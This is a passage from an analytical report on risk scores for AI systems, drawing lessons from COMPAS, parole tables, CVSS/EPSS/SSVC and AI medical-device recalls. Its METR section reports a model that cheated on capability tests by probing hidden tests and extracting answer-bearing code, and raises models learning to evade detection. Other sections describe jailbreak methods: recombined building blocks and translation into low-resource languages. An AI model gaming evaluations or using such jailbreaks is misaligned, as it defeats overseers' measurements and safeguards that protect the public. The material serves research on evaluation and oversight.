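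The same would happen with AI. If another country's systems were a quarter as likely to cause harm as those in the invented population, about 4% of the same instrument's flags would be right, instead of 14%. A regulator there that copied the first country's threshold and table of probabilities would withdraw systems that posed less than a third of the risk it intended as the cutoff.

Predictions also become less accurate over time, as the Illinois parole table's did. *Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* describes OxMore, a tool that updates a person's predicted risk as months pass without an offence. Predictions that ignored this time built up significant errors.

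The usual remedy is to test an instrument on later cases and then adjust it. Sivak, Forsman and colleagues (2026) did this for FoVOx in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*. They followed 767 Swedish patients discharged between 2014 and 2023 and developed an updated version with extra clinical items. FoVOx was the only one of the 36 instruments in Ogonah and colleagues' review for which a study had reported calibration. Swedish national registers made the work possible by recording later offences for everyone in the group, but no comparable register exists for AI systems.

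Risk scores are hardest to validate when the harm is rare. A common rule of thumb is that a validation sample should include at least 100 harmful outcomes, which means following 5,000 systems if 2% of them cause harm. Instruments for assessing the risk of violent extremism have the same problem. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* found only 20 studies to review and concluded that the evidence was still too limited to guide the choice of an instrument. Another review had reached a similar conclusion in 2016, and practitioners had started using more of these instruments since then.

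### From a group's rate to a single case

Fazel and his co-authors thought that instruments could roughly sort people into groups but could not "safely determine criminal prognosis in an individual case", as quoted by The Learning Disabilities Elf. Hart, Michie and Cooke went further and used a specific calculation to argue that individual forecasts are "virtually meaningless".

Suppose 40 of 100 men with a certain score commit a violent offence. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50% for the group's rate. Hart, Michie and Cooke used the same formula with a sample size of 1 to find the margin of error for one man. The resulting interval, about 4% to 92%, is too wide to be useful to a judge.

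Critics replied that the second calculation is meaningless because the formula needs a proportion observed in the sample, and in a sample of one man that proportion can only be 0% or 100%. Collecting more cases reduces uncertainty about the group's rate but not about whether a particular man will be one of the 40, which a forecast of 40% already expresses. The critics also pointed out that a judge has to make a decision anyway, and that decisions would be less accurate without the instrument. In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) returned to the precision of estimates for individuals, given that courts use these instruments for "life-and-death decisions".

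The critics are right about the formula, but the objection still holds in one respect. Men with the same score can differ in ways the instrument does not record. A 40% offending rate among 100 men could arise because each had a 40% risk, or because 40 were certain to offend and 60 were certain not to. A judge who knows nothing more should still use 40%, but has good reason to look for the missing information.

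For AI systems, uncertainty about the group is the more serious problem. Suppose an assessor finds ten comparable systems, of which three caused serious harm. Even if the ten really are comparable, the Wilson interval for their rate of serious harm runs from about 11% to 60%. With the invented costs used earlier, an operator should restrict a system at 11% and withdraw it at anything above 20%, so the operator could not tell from this evidence which to do.

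### CVSS against real attacks

Software security has much better data, because thousands of flaws come to light each year and security companies record which ones attackers use. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci tested CVSS with a method from medicine, where researchers can find out whether smoking causes lung cancer by comparing patients who have the disease with similar people who don't. In *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013), an early version of their work, the "patients" were flaws that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. The comparison flaws came from a collection of published exploits, the exploit kits criminals trade, and the US national database of flaws.

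Allodi and Massacci controlled for the software, the year and the type of damage, since Symantec might detect attacks on some products or in some years better than others. They drew 400 random samples for each comparison and checked whether high CVSS scores went with real attacks. They concluded in their 2014 journal article that fixing flaws because of a high CVSS score was no better than picking them at random. Flaws with exploits for sale on black markets were a much better choice. Resilient Cyber repeats the finding about CVSS scores in arguing against using severity alone.

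Case-control studies can show whether a score separates harmful cases from harmless ones, but not how likely a given case is to cause harm, because the researchers decide how many harmless cases to include. Ogonah and colleagues left most such studies out of their review for this reason.

CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 directive to federal agencies, explains why severity is a poor guide to which flaws attackers will use. Fewer than 4% of known flaws had ever been used in an attack. Many critical flaws are hard to exploit, and attackers often chain several lower-rated flaws together. The directive also reports that, of the flaws attackers did use, 42% were exploited on the day of disclosure and half within two days, so a score has to be available quickly to be useful.

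The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a software flaw within the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, it draws on more than 1,400 features of each flaw and on data from companies that monitor attacks. Its third version performed 82% better than earlier ones, and a strategy based on it could cover the same risk as one based on CVSS with an eighth of the repairs.

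In an invented example, attackers will use 40 of 1,000 flaws. One security team repairs the 400 flaws with the highest CVSS scores. If the score is no better than chance, the team catches 16 of the 40, and only 4% of its repairs were needed. A second team, using EPSS, catches the same 16 and misses the same 24, but it makes only 50 repairs, of which 32% were needed.

EPSS can improve because its developers learn within 30 days whether each forecast was right, but they learn only about attacks that someone detects. The probability also leaves out how much damage an attack would do to a particular organisation, so a hospital and a bakery with the same flaw get the same score.

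### The new US deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04*, issued on 10 June 2026, replaced CVSS with SSVC for setting federal repair deadlines. It uses four questions: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and whether the attack gives them partial or total control. ExecutiveGov, a news site, reports that the directive revokes two older directives, including the one with the 15-day and 30-day deadlines.

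The four answers can combine in 16 ways. *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the result for each combination. The guide comes from CERT/CC, the security centre that helped to develop the method.

| Can outsiders reach the system? | Can attackers automate the attack? | No known attacks, partial control | No known attacks, total control | Known attacks, partial control | Known attacks, total control |
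|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days and a forensic check |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days and a forensic check |

A flaw that attackers are known to have used must be fixed within 14 days. A flaw that would give attackers total control can be left until the next upgrade if nobody has used it, outsiders can't reach the system and the attack can't be automated. Neither Anthropic's jailbreak scale nor the Frontier Model Forum's has an axis for whether anyone has used a jailbreak to cause harm, and this evidence suggests that both should add one.

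The directive is a sign that CISA no longer trusts severity as a trigger, but it does not test the new table. Agencies had 180 days to comply, until early December 2026, so it is too soon to compare results. Some of the answers the table needs may also be missing. CISA says it publishes three of the four for every catalogued flaw, but VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, puts the coverage at 45.8%. VulnCheck has an interest in pointing out gaps, but if its figure is right, agencies will have to grade more than half of all flaws themselves, and their assessors may disagree.

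### Recalls of AI medical devices

Medical devices are one of the few areas with records of both how an AI product was tested before sale and whether it was later recalled. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to the agency's recall database. Almost all had been cleared through the 510(k) route, which does not require new trials on patients. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls, and the most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

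The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it, after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, so close monitoring in the first year looks worthwhile.

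Missing validation would still be a weak reason to withdraw a device. If half of the devices lacked validation, an odds ratio of 2.8 would mean that about 9% of the unvalidated devices were recalled, compared with 3.5% of the others. A regulator that withdrew every unvalidated device would therefore withdraw about ten that were never recalled for each one that was. A better response would be to require the missing study, and Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse if the manufacturer does not supply confirming data.

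Recall counts also measure decisions to recall devices rather than injuries. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early, but large companies also sell more units and may look harder for faults. If they do look harder, a score trained on recalls would penalize the firms that monitor their products best. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers, which came from public records.

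### What tests of AI models measure

Many AI risk scores use test results as items, so they depend on whether the tests measure what their names suggest. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The benchmarks often lacked a clear or agreed definition of the ability they were meant to measure, and only about one in six included a statistical test of its results. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise closely with a model's general ability. A risk score that used such a benchmark would tend to rate more capable models as safer.

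How assessors score a test can matter as much as what is in it. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a software task that the model completes half of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

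The estimate depended on how METR treated those attempts. The last column of the table applies an invented rule that any model with a time horizon above 50 hours must be restricted.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Restricted under a 50-hour rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
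| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Under the standard method, even the upper end of the confidence interval is below 50 hours, so an official who saw only that row would feel safe. The interval accounts for chance variation in the results but not for the choice of scoring rule. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure.

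Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure honest work. In a risk score, however, it gives a model that cheats more a lower score for capability, even though cheating is itself a reason for concern. An assessor could avoid this by reporting the rate of cheating separately and requiring a closer look at any model whose side of the threshold depends on how cheating is scored.

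METR used other evidence, including benchmark results supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far less bad behaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. A falling score could then mean either that the model had improved or that the test had stopped working, and an assessor could not determine which by running the same test again.

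### How to test a jailbreak scale

The developers behind the CJS scale and the Forum's framework could test both in the same stages. To measure agreement, they could have several teams, including some from competing developers and government, grade 60 jailbreaks on every axis without seeing each other's answers. Disagreement about capability gain would matter most, since both schemes give that grade special weight.

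They could then use Allodi and Massacci's design. The cases would be jailbreaks found in investigations of real misuse. Researchers would match each one with a jailbreak that was reported in the same month against the same model but never found in such an investigation. If 30 of 50 misused jailbreaks had a high or critical rating, compared with 15 of the 50 others, the odds of such a rating would be 3.5 times as great for the misused ones. That would be good evidence that the scale ranks jailbreaks sensibly, but it would not give the probability that a CJS-4 jailbreak leads to an attack.

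Researchers would need grades assigned before the misuse. A jailbreak becomes easier to discover as more people use it, so an assessor who graded it afterwards would give it a higher score, making the scale look more predictive than it was. Researchers would also need to know how quickly developers fixed each jailbreak. If developers fix critical jailbreaks within hours and leave minor ones for months, the minor ones may cause more harm even though the ratings were right.

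### Whether scores improve decisions

An accurate score may still change nothing if people override it, as Kentucky's judges kept doing. The best way to test whether using a score reduces harm is a randomised trial. Abderhalden and colleagues (2008) ran one in 14 acute psychiatric wards in Switzerland. In the intervention wards, staff scored new patients for risk of violence and had to consider preventive measures for those with high scores. Severe aggressive incidents fell by 41% after adjustment, and the use of coercive measures fell by 27%.

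Troquete and colleagues (2013) found no such benefit in three Dutch outpatient clinics, where case managers combined a risk instrument with shared care planning. The proportion of clients involved in violent or criminal incidents did not differ significantly between this approach and usual care. This may be because ward staff see their patients every day and can act on a score at once, while outpatient clinics have fewer ways to intervene. If so, a risk score for AI systems will be more useful to an operator that can restrict a system within an hour than to an authority that has to open a procedure first.

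Randomising real decisions about dangerous AI systems would be unethical, but researchers could run a trial using past incidents. They would give panels of officials the evidence available at the time and show half of the panels the risk scores as well. They could then check whether the panels with scores agreed more often and chose responses that looked better given what was learned later.

### Selective labels

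All of these tests require the outcome of each case, and withdrawing a system prevents anyone from observing whether it would have caused harm. Suppose an authority withdraws all 114 flagged systems in the invented population and later sees four of the other 886 cause serious harm. It never learns that 16 of the withdrawn systems would have done so and 98 would not. Its record would be the same if all 114 had been dangerous, or none. Based on that record, the instrument's positive predictive value could be anything from 0% to 100%, and its sensitivity anything from 0% to 97%.

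Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, writing about settings such as bail. Burgess's 1928 table had the same limitation. A parole board had released all 3,000 men in it, so Burgess could not know how the men the board refused would have behaved.

Restriction causes a milder version of the problem. If systems with a 14% risk of harm are restricted, and the restriction removes 80% of that risk, only about 3% will cause harm. An analyst who ignored the restriction would conclude that the score had overstated the risk fivefold and might recommend a higher threshold for restriction, which would allow the harm that the restriction had been preventing.

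Officials also learn more from leaving a dangerous system in service than from withdrawing a harmless one. The first mistake causes an incident with victims and an inquiry, while the second leads only to complaints from the developer and users, who would complain even if the withdrawal were justified. Over time this pushes officials towards lower thresholds, regardless of which mistake does more harm. The developer has the opposite incentive, and can claim after any withdrawal that the system would have caused no harm.

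### Partial remedies

A staged return, in which a few users get the system back first, recovers some of the missing evidence. If 1,000 customers use it for a month without serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 customers a month by the rule of three, so the first stage can rule out only fairly common harms. The evidence is better if the operator picks the users at random. The known US organisations that got Mythos 5 back first were a safer choice, but their good conduct would be weak evidence of how the public would use a model.

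Retesting is less dangerous because the system stays out of service. The operator can check whether the original fault still occurs. It can also run stored requests through the withdrawn system, without sending anyone the answers, so that reviewers see what it would have produced. They can see harmful outputs this way but not the consequences. Replaying requests also works poorly for agents, because each step an agent takes depends on how other systems responded to the previous one. The operator must also still have the requests. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it would have to replay the requests within that time.

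Another test is to compare a withdrawn system with similar systems left in service. Researchers could check for misuse of the eight models that reproduced Amazon's exploit demonstration in Anthropic's tests during the 18 days Fable 5 was offline. If attackers gained much from that ability, some harm should have appeared through those models. Finding none would support Anthropic's view that the danger was small, but only weakly, because attackers may hide their work and 18 days is short. Researchers can also compare countries when one blocks a system that stays available in others, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023.

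Economists who study bail use a more systematic version of this comparison. Courts often assign cases to judges almost at random, and some judges release many more people than others. Economists can use the behavior of the additional people released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by stricter judges might have behaved. Regulators with different thresholds could provide similar evidence about AI systems, but there are few systems to compare, and nobody assigns them to regulators at random.

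The most direct remedy is to leave some flagged systems in service, chosen at random. If an authority did this with 20 of the 114, it should expect about three to cause the harm. Seeing exactly three would put the true rate between about 5% and 36%, a rough estimate given the harm allowed in order to get it. Such a test could be acceptable when the harm is minor and reversible, such as poor answers from a shopping assistant, and the authority monitors the systems closely. It would be indefensible when the harm is an attack on a hospital or power grid. For harms of that kind, an authority will have to rely on retests and comparisons, and should record before each withdrawal what it expects them to show.

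## Unequal error rates across groups

A risk score can predict well overall and make far more mistakes about one group than another. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. A score for AI systems could have the same problem. The groups might be kinds of system, the people a system harms, or the people who lose a useful system when an authority withdraws it.

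### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10 based on a questionnaire that covers matters such as past arrests, employment, housing and drug use, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for new offences. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted anyone jailed for a new offence within two years as a reoffender, and treated a score of 5 or more, which the tool labels medium or high, as a prediction of reoffending.

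The false positive rate in the table is the share of non-reoffenders who had scored medium or high. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had scored low.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored medium or high | 1,369 | 505 |
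| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have scored medium or high. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have scored low. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

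Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a medium or high score meant much the same in both groups, since 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with such scores reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in a separate response, found similar reoffending rates for both groups at each score. ProPublica answered that the test might serve its customers, mainly judges, but looked very different to the defendants it had wrongly classified as future criminals.

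Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that the gap in error rates remained at a higher cutoff than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before adjustment, and 1.7 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, past offences and the seriousness of the charge.

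*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica's two-year sample mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. This distorted the predictive values but had little effect on the error rates, because a false positive rate depends only on people who did not reoffend and a false negative rate only on people who did.

### Why both sides could be right

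ProPublica and Northpointe were using different ratios from the same four counts, and an identity in Chouldechova's paper connects them. In a group with base rate *p*, the instrument correctly flags a share *p*(1 − FNR) of all members, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying these two terms gives the share of the group that the instrument wrongly flags. Dividing by the harmless share, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate:

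FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Would not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, flagged | 200 | 80 |
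| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The same share of flagged people reoffend in both groups, and the instrument fails to flag the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. In Broward County, if only 39% of Black defendants had reoffended and their positive predictive value and false negative rate had stayed the same, their false positive rate would have been about 27% instead of 45%. By this calculation, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates.

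Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within each group, not just overall
- the same average score in both groups for people who reoffend
- the same average score in both groups for people who do not.

"Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a risk score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every case perfectly. The first condition is that the score is calibrated within each group, so that of the cases given a 30% risk, about 30% have the predicted outcome. The second is that cases with the outcome have the same average score in every group, and the third is that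 cases without the outcome do too.

A short calculation shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who reoffend and *y* the average score of people who don't. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to

*y* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *x*).

If both groups have the same *x* and *y* but different values of *p*, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, all three conditions can be met, most simply by giving everyone the same score, but that score is useless for decisions.

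Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that meeting all three conditions even approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, so replacing a formula with a panel of experts would not avoid the conflict.

### Are unequal error rates unfair?

The case for equal error rates starts from the idea that two defendants who would not reoffend seem to have an equal claim not to be locked up. Chouldechova calculated the effect of unequal error rates under a simple rule that gives everyone with a high score a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With 12 extra months and the Broward County figures, a Black defendant who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months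 more on average than a white one. If a high score led to help instead of punishment, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) denies that equal error rates are necessary for fairness. He imagines people who each receive a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then enter one of two rooms at random. A forecaster reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. The forecaster ignores the rooms, so nobody is treated unfairly because of their room.

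| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The error rates differ even though the base rates are equal, because the coins in room A are easier to predict. Hedden examined 11 proposed statistical tests of fairness, and this forecaster fails all of them except calibration within groups.

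Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, object on related grounds to using error rates to measure fairness. A group's error rate depends on all its members, including those far from the threshold, so it can change even when the decision-maker treats borderline cases the same way. For example, a developer with 100 harmless AI systems, 20 of them wrongly flagged, has a false positive rate of 20%. If it releases another 100 trivial systems that nobody would flag, its rate falls to 10%, although the original 20 are still wrongly flagged.

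Corbett-Davies and Goel generally prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. When groups have different distributions of risk, equalising their error rates can mean detaining lower-risk people from one group while releasing higher-risk people from another. The philosopher Robert Long similarly argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure.

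Calibration is not sufficient either. A bank could score loan applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore their income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood defaulted at similar rates, the scores would be calibrated by race, but the bank could still use them to refuse loans to creditworthy Black applicants in poorer areas. A score can also be calibrated by race but not by sex. In Broward County, fewer than half of the women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. By giving both groups the same score, the tool overstated the women's risk.

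Other researchers doubt how far the coin example applies. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with three colleagues. Someone can learn a coin's bias by tossing that coin a thousand times, but forecasts about people come from data on other people. Equal error rates might therefore still be necessary for fair forecasts about people, even if Hedden is right about coins. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that calibration is not necessary for fairness and that correcting unequal false positive rates afterwards may be acceptable.

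Hellman (2020) takes a position between the two sides in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*. She argues that equal predictive values concern what to believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. She sees a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as a reason to suspect unfairness, but not as unfair in itself.

Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates aren't always unfair, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. He accepts that a gap in error rates may be evidence of a problem. A regulator who finds such a gap should check whether it comes from different base rates, poorer information about one group, or faulty records of harm.

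### Biased records of harm

ProPublica and Northpointe both relied on records of new arrests, but many offenders are never caught. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, that group will appear to reoffend more.

Suppose 40% of people in each of two groups reoffend, and police catch 75% of the reoffenders in the first group and 50% in the second. The recorded base rates will be 30% and 20%. A score calibrated to those records will rate the first group as more dangerous, and checking the score against the same records will not reveal the error. Northpointe's defence therefore works only if arrests reflect offending equally well in both groups.

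Corbett-Davies and Goel note that practitioners often predict arrests for violent crime instead, because these seem less affected by differences in policing. But such arrests are also rarer and harder to predict. ProPublica found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit a violent crime went on to do so.

Records of AI incidents are likely to have the same fault, because the number of reports depends partly on how good each developer's reporting channel is. Researchers who calibrated a score to those reports could wrongly conclude that a developer with a good channel had more dangerous systems, and that the score treated all developers fairly.

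### Groups of AI systems

An authority might compare open models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, small developers' systems with large developers' systems, or domestic systems with foreign ones. Suppose that 4% of open systems and 1% of closed ones would cause serious harm, and that an instrument has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% in both groups. The error rates are equal, but 25% of the flagged open systems would cause serious harm, compared with only 7% of the flagged closed ones.

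An authority that restricts systems with at least a 10% probability of harm would restrict the flagged open systems and leave the flagged closed ones in service. Developers of open systems might call this discrimination, although the same limit applies to everyone. The authority could justify the difference if it had measured the two base rates. If it had assumed that open systems were four times as dangerous, the difference would only reflect that assumption.

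Being either large or small can raise a developer's risk score. Large developers have more users and therefore more incident reports. Small developers may have less documentation, and a score that counts missing evidence as a sign of danger will penalise them whether or not their systems are worse. Companies have a weaker claim to equal treatment than defendants facing jail, but a score that wrongly favours large or domestic companies can still drive useful competitors out of the market.

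Testing every system the same way avoids some of these problems. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published a comparison of the safeguards on four models, described in its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote software to recombine them, and ran several hundred thousand prompts under identical conditions. They estimated how much an attacker using their tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as cyberattacks or chemical weapons.

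| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across every field tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The differences are large enough to matter even if the dollar figures are rough. If one model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try another, so an authority that examines only the best-known developers may miss the models that are easiest to exploit. But all four models come from large American companies, so the comparison cannot show whether open systems, or those from foreign or small developers, are safer or more dangerous.

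Fable 5 was one of the two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's test, but that result does not settle whether the US government's June order against it was a false positive. FAR.AI published its results four weeks after Fable 5 had returned with a new classifier, so it may have tested stronger safeguards than those in place in June. FAR.AI also looked for universal jailbreaks, whereas the dispute was about a narrow one. Finally, it measured how hard the safeguards were to break, but not how much harm each model could do once they were broken.

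FAR.AI says that it held some attacks back and that its main figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. It warns that an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. FAR.AI also promotes a minimum standard for safeguards alongside the ranking, so it has an interest in showing that developers need one.

### AI judges and their own outputs

An AI model that grades answers may treat systems unequally even when they all receive the same prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the verdicts of AI judges with those of people. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave its own about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers thought they had too little data to establish a bias.

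Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found stronger evidence in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They asked models to judge summaries of news articles and to identify their own. Training models to recognise their own summaries better also increased their preference for them. These studies tested how older models judge quality, so they do not show how much a current judge would understate harm in its own answers.

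Even a moderate bias could change a decision. Suppose two models each give harmful answers in 5% of conversations. A judge built on the first model detects 60% of that model's harmful answers and 80% of the second model's. It therefore reports rates of 3% and 4%, and a 3.5% limit would restrict only the second model.

Zhang and colleagues' method of correcting an AI judge with a sample of human labels would help only with a separate correction for each model. In this example, the judge understates harm by two percentage points for the first model and one for the second. If reviewers pooled equal samples from both, they would add 1.5 points to each and get 4.5% and 5.5%, so the false gap would remain. Separate corrections would give the true figure of 5% for both.

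### People harmed by a system left in service

A system's average rate of harmful answers can be low even when it seriously harms a small group. Suppose 2% of a system's conversations are in a minority language, and the system gives harmful answers in 20% of those but 0.2% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.6%. An operator that acts only when the overall rate exceeds 1% would not act.

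Under-reporting makes the problem harder to see. The table covers a million conversations with this system, assuming users report 2% of harmful answers in the minority language and 10% of harmful answers in other languages.

| | Minority language | All other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Harmful answers | 4,000 | 1,960 |
| Reports | 80 | 196 |
| Reports per 10,000 conversations | 40 | 2 |

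Speakers of the minority language receive two-thirds of the harmful answers but submit only 29% of the reports. An operator who looked only at the number of reports would think most harmful answers went to other users. Dividing reports by use reveals that the problem is worse in the minority language but understates the gap, since the report rate is only 20 times as high there while the rate of harmful answers is 100 times as high.

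In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 with harmful questions in several languages. When the researchers made no deliberate attempt to defeat the safeguards, the models were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in languages with little training data as in languages with a lot.

The same weakness helps attackers. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests into other languages, gave them to GPT-4, and translated its answers back into English. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English but 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79% of the requests. Both studies used models from 2023, so current gaps may be much smaller, but a developer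 has to test in each language to know.

Random samples contain few conversations from small groups. If reviewers check 3,000 conversations a day, about 60 will be in a language with 2% of use, and three in a language with 0.1%. By the rule of three, reviewers need about 300 conversations without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1%. That takes five days for the first language and 100 days for the second. They could instead sample 300 conversations from each of ten languages and finish in one day. To calculate the overall rate, they would weight each language by its share of use.

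### People who lose a useful system

When an authority wrongly withdraws a system, users who can switch to another product lose little. But a blind person who relies on the system to describe images, or a small company that cannot afford to rebuild its software around a new model, may have no good alternative.

Suppose a system has 1,000 users. If it is withdrawn, 950 of them can switch to another system and lose one unit each. The other 50 cannot switch and lose 40 units each. The total loss is 2,950 units, and the 50 bear about two-thirds of it. An operator who asked a few typical users might estimate the total at 1,000. If a missed harm would cause a loss of 50,000 units, the rule for weighing the two errors sets the withdrawal threshold at 5.6% with the correct total and 2% with the lower one. An operator who overlooked the 50 users would therefore withdraw the system too readily.

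Restrictions can also fall unevenly, especially when an automated filter applies them. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive compared with other tweets. A filter with that fault would block more harmless requests from Black users, even if its overall error rate were low. Similarly, filters for cyberattacks are likely to burden security staff, because their legitimate work most resembles an attack.

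Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a single threshold can serve each community well when the harms and benefits of a decision fall mostly within that community. With AI, they often fall on different groups. A coding assistant might benefit programmers while an attack written with it harms a hospital's patients. Neither group weighs both effects for itself, so an authority has to count the losses of each.

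Both errors can harm the same people. Speakers of a minority language may get the most harmful answers and have the fewest alternatives. For example, blocking the system in their language would protect them from bad medical advice but might leave them with no medical advice in that language. It is usually better to start by restricting the dangerous uses and improving the system's performance in that language, and to withdraw it fully only if those measures are not enough.

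### Separate thresholds

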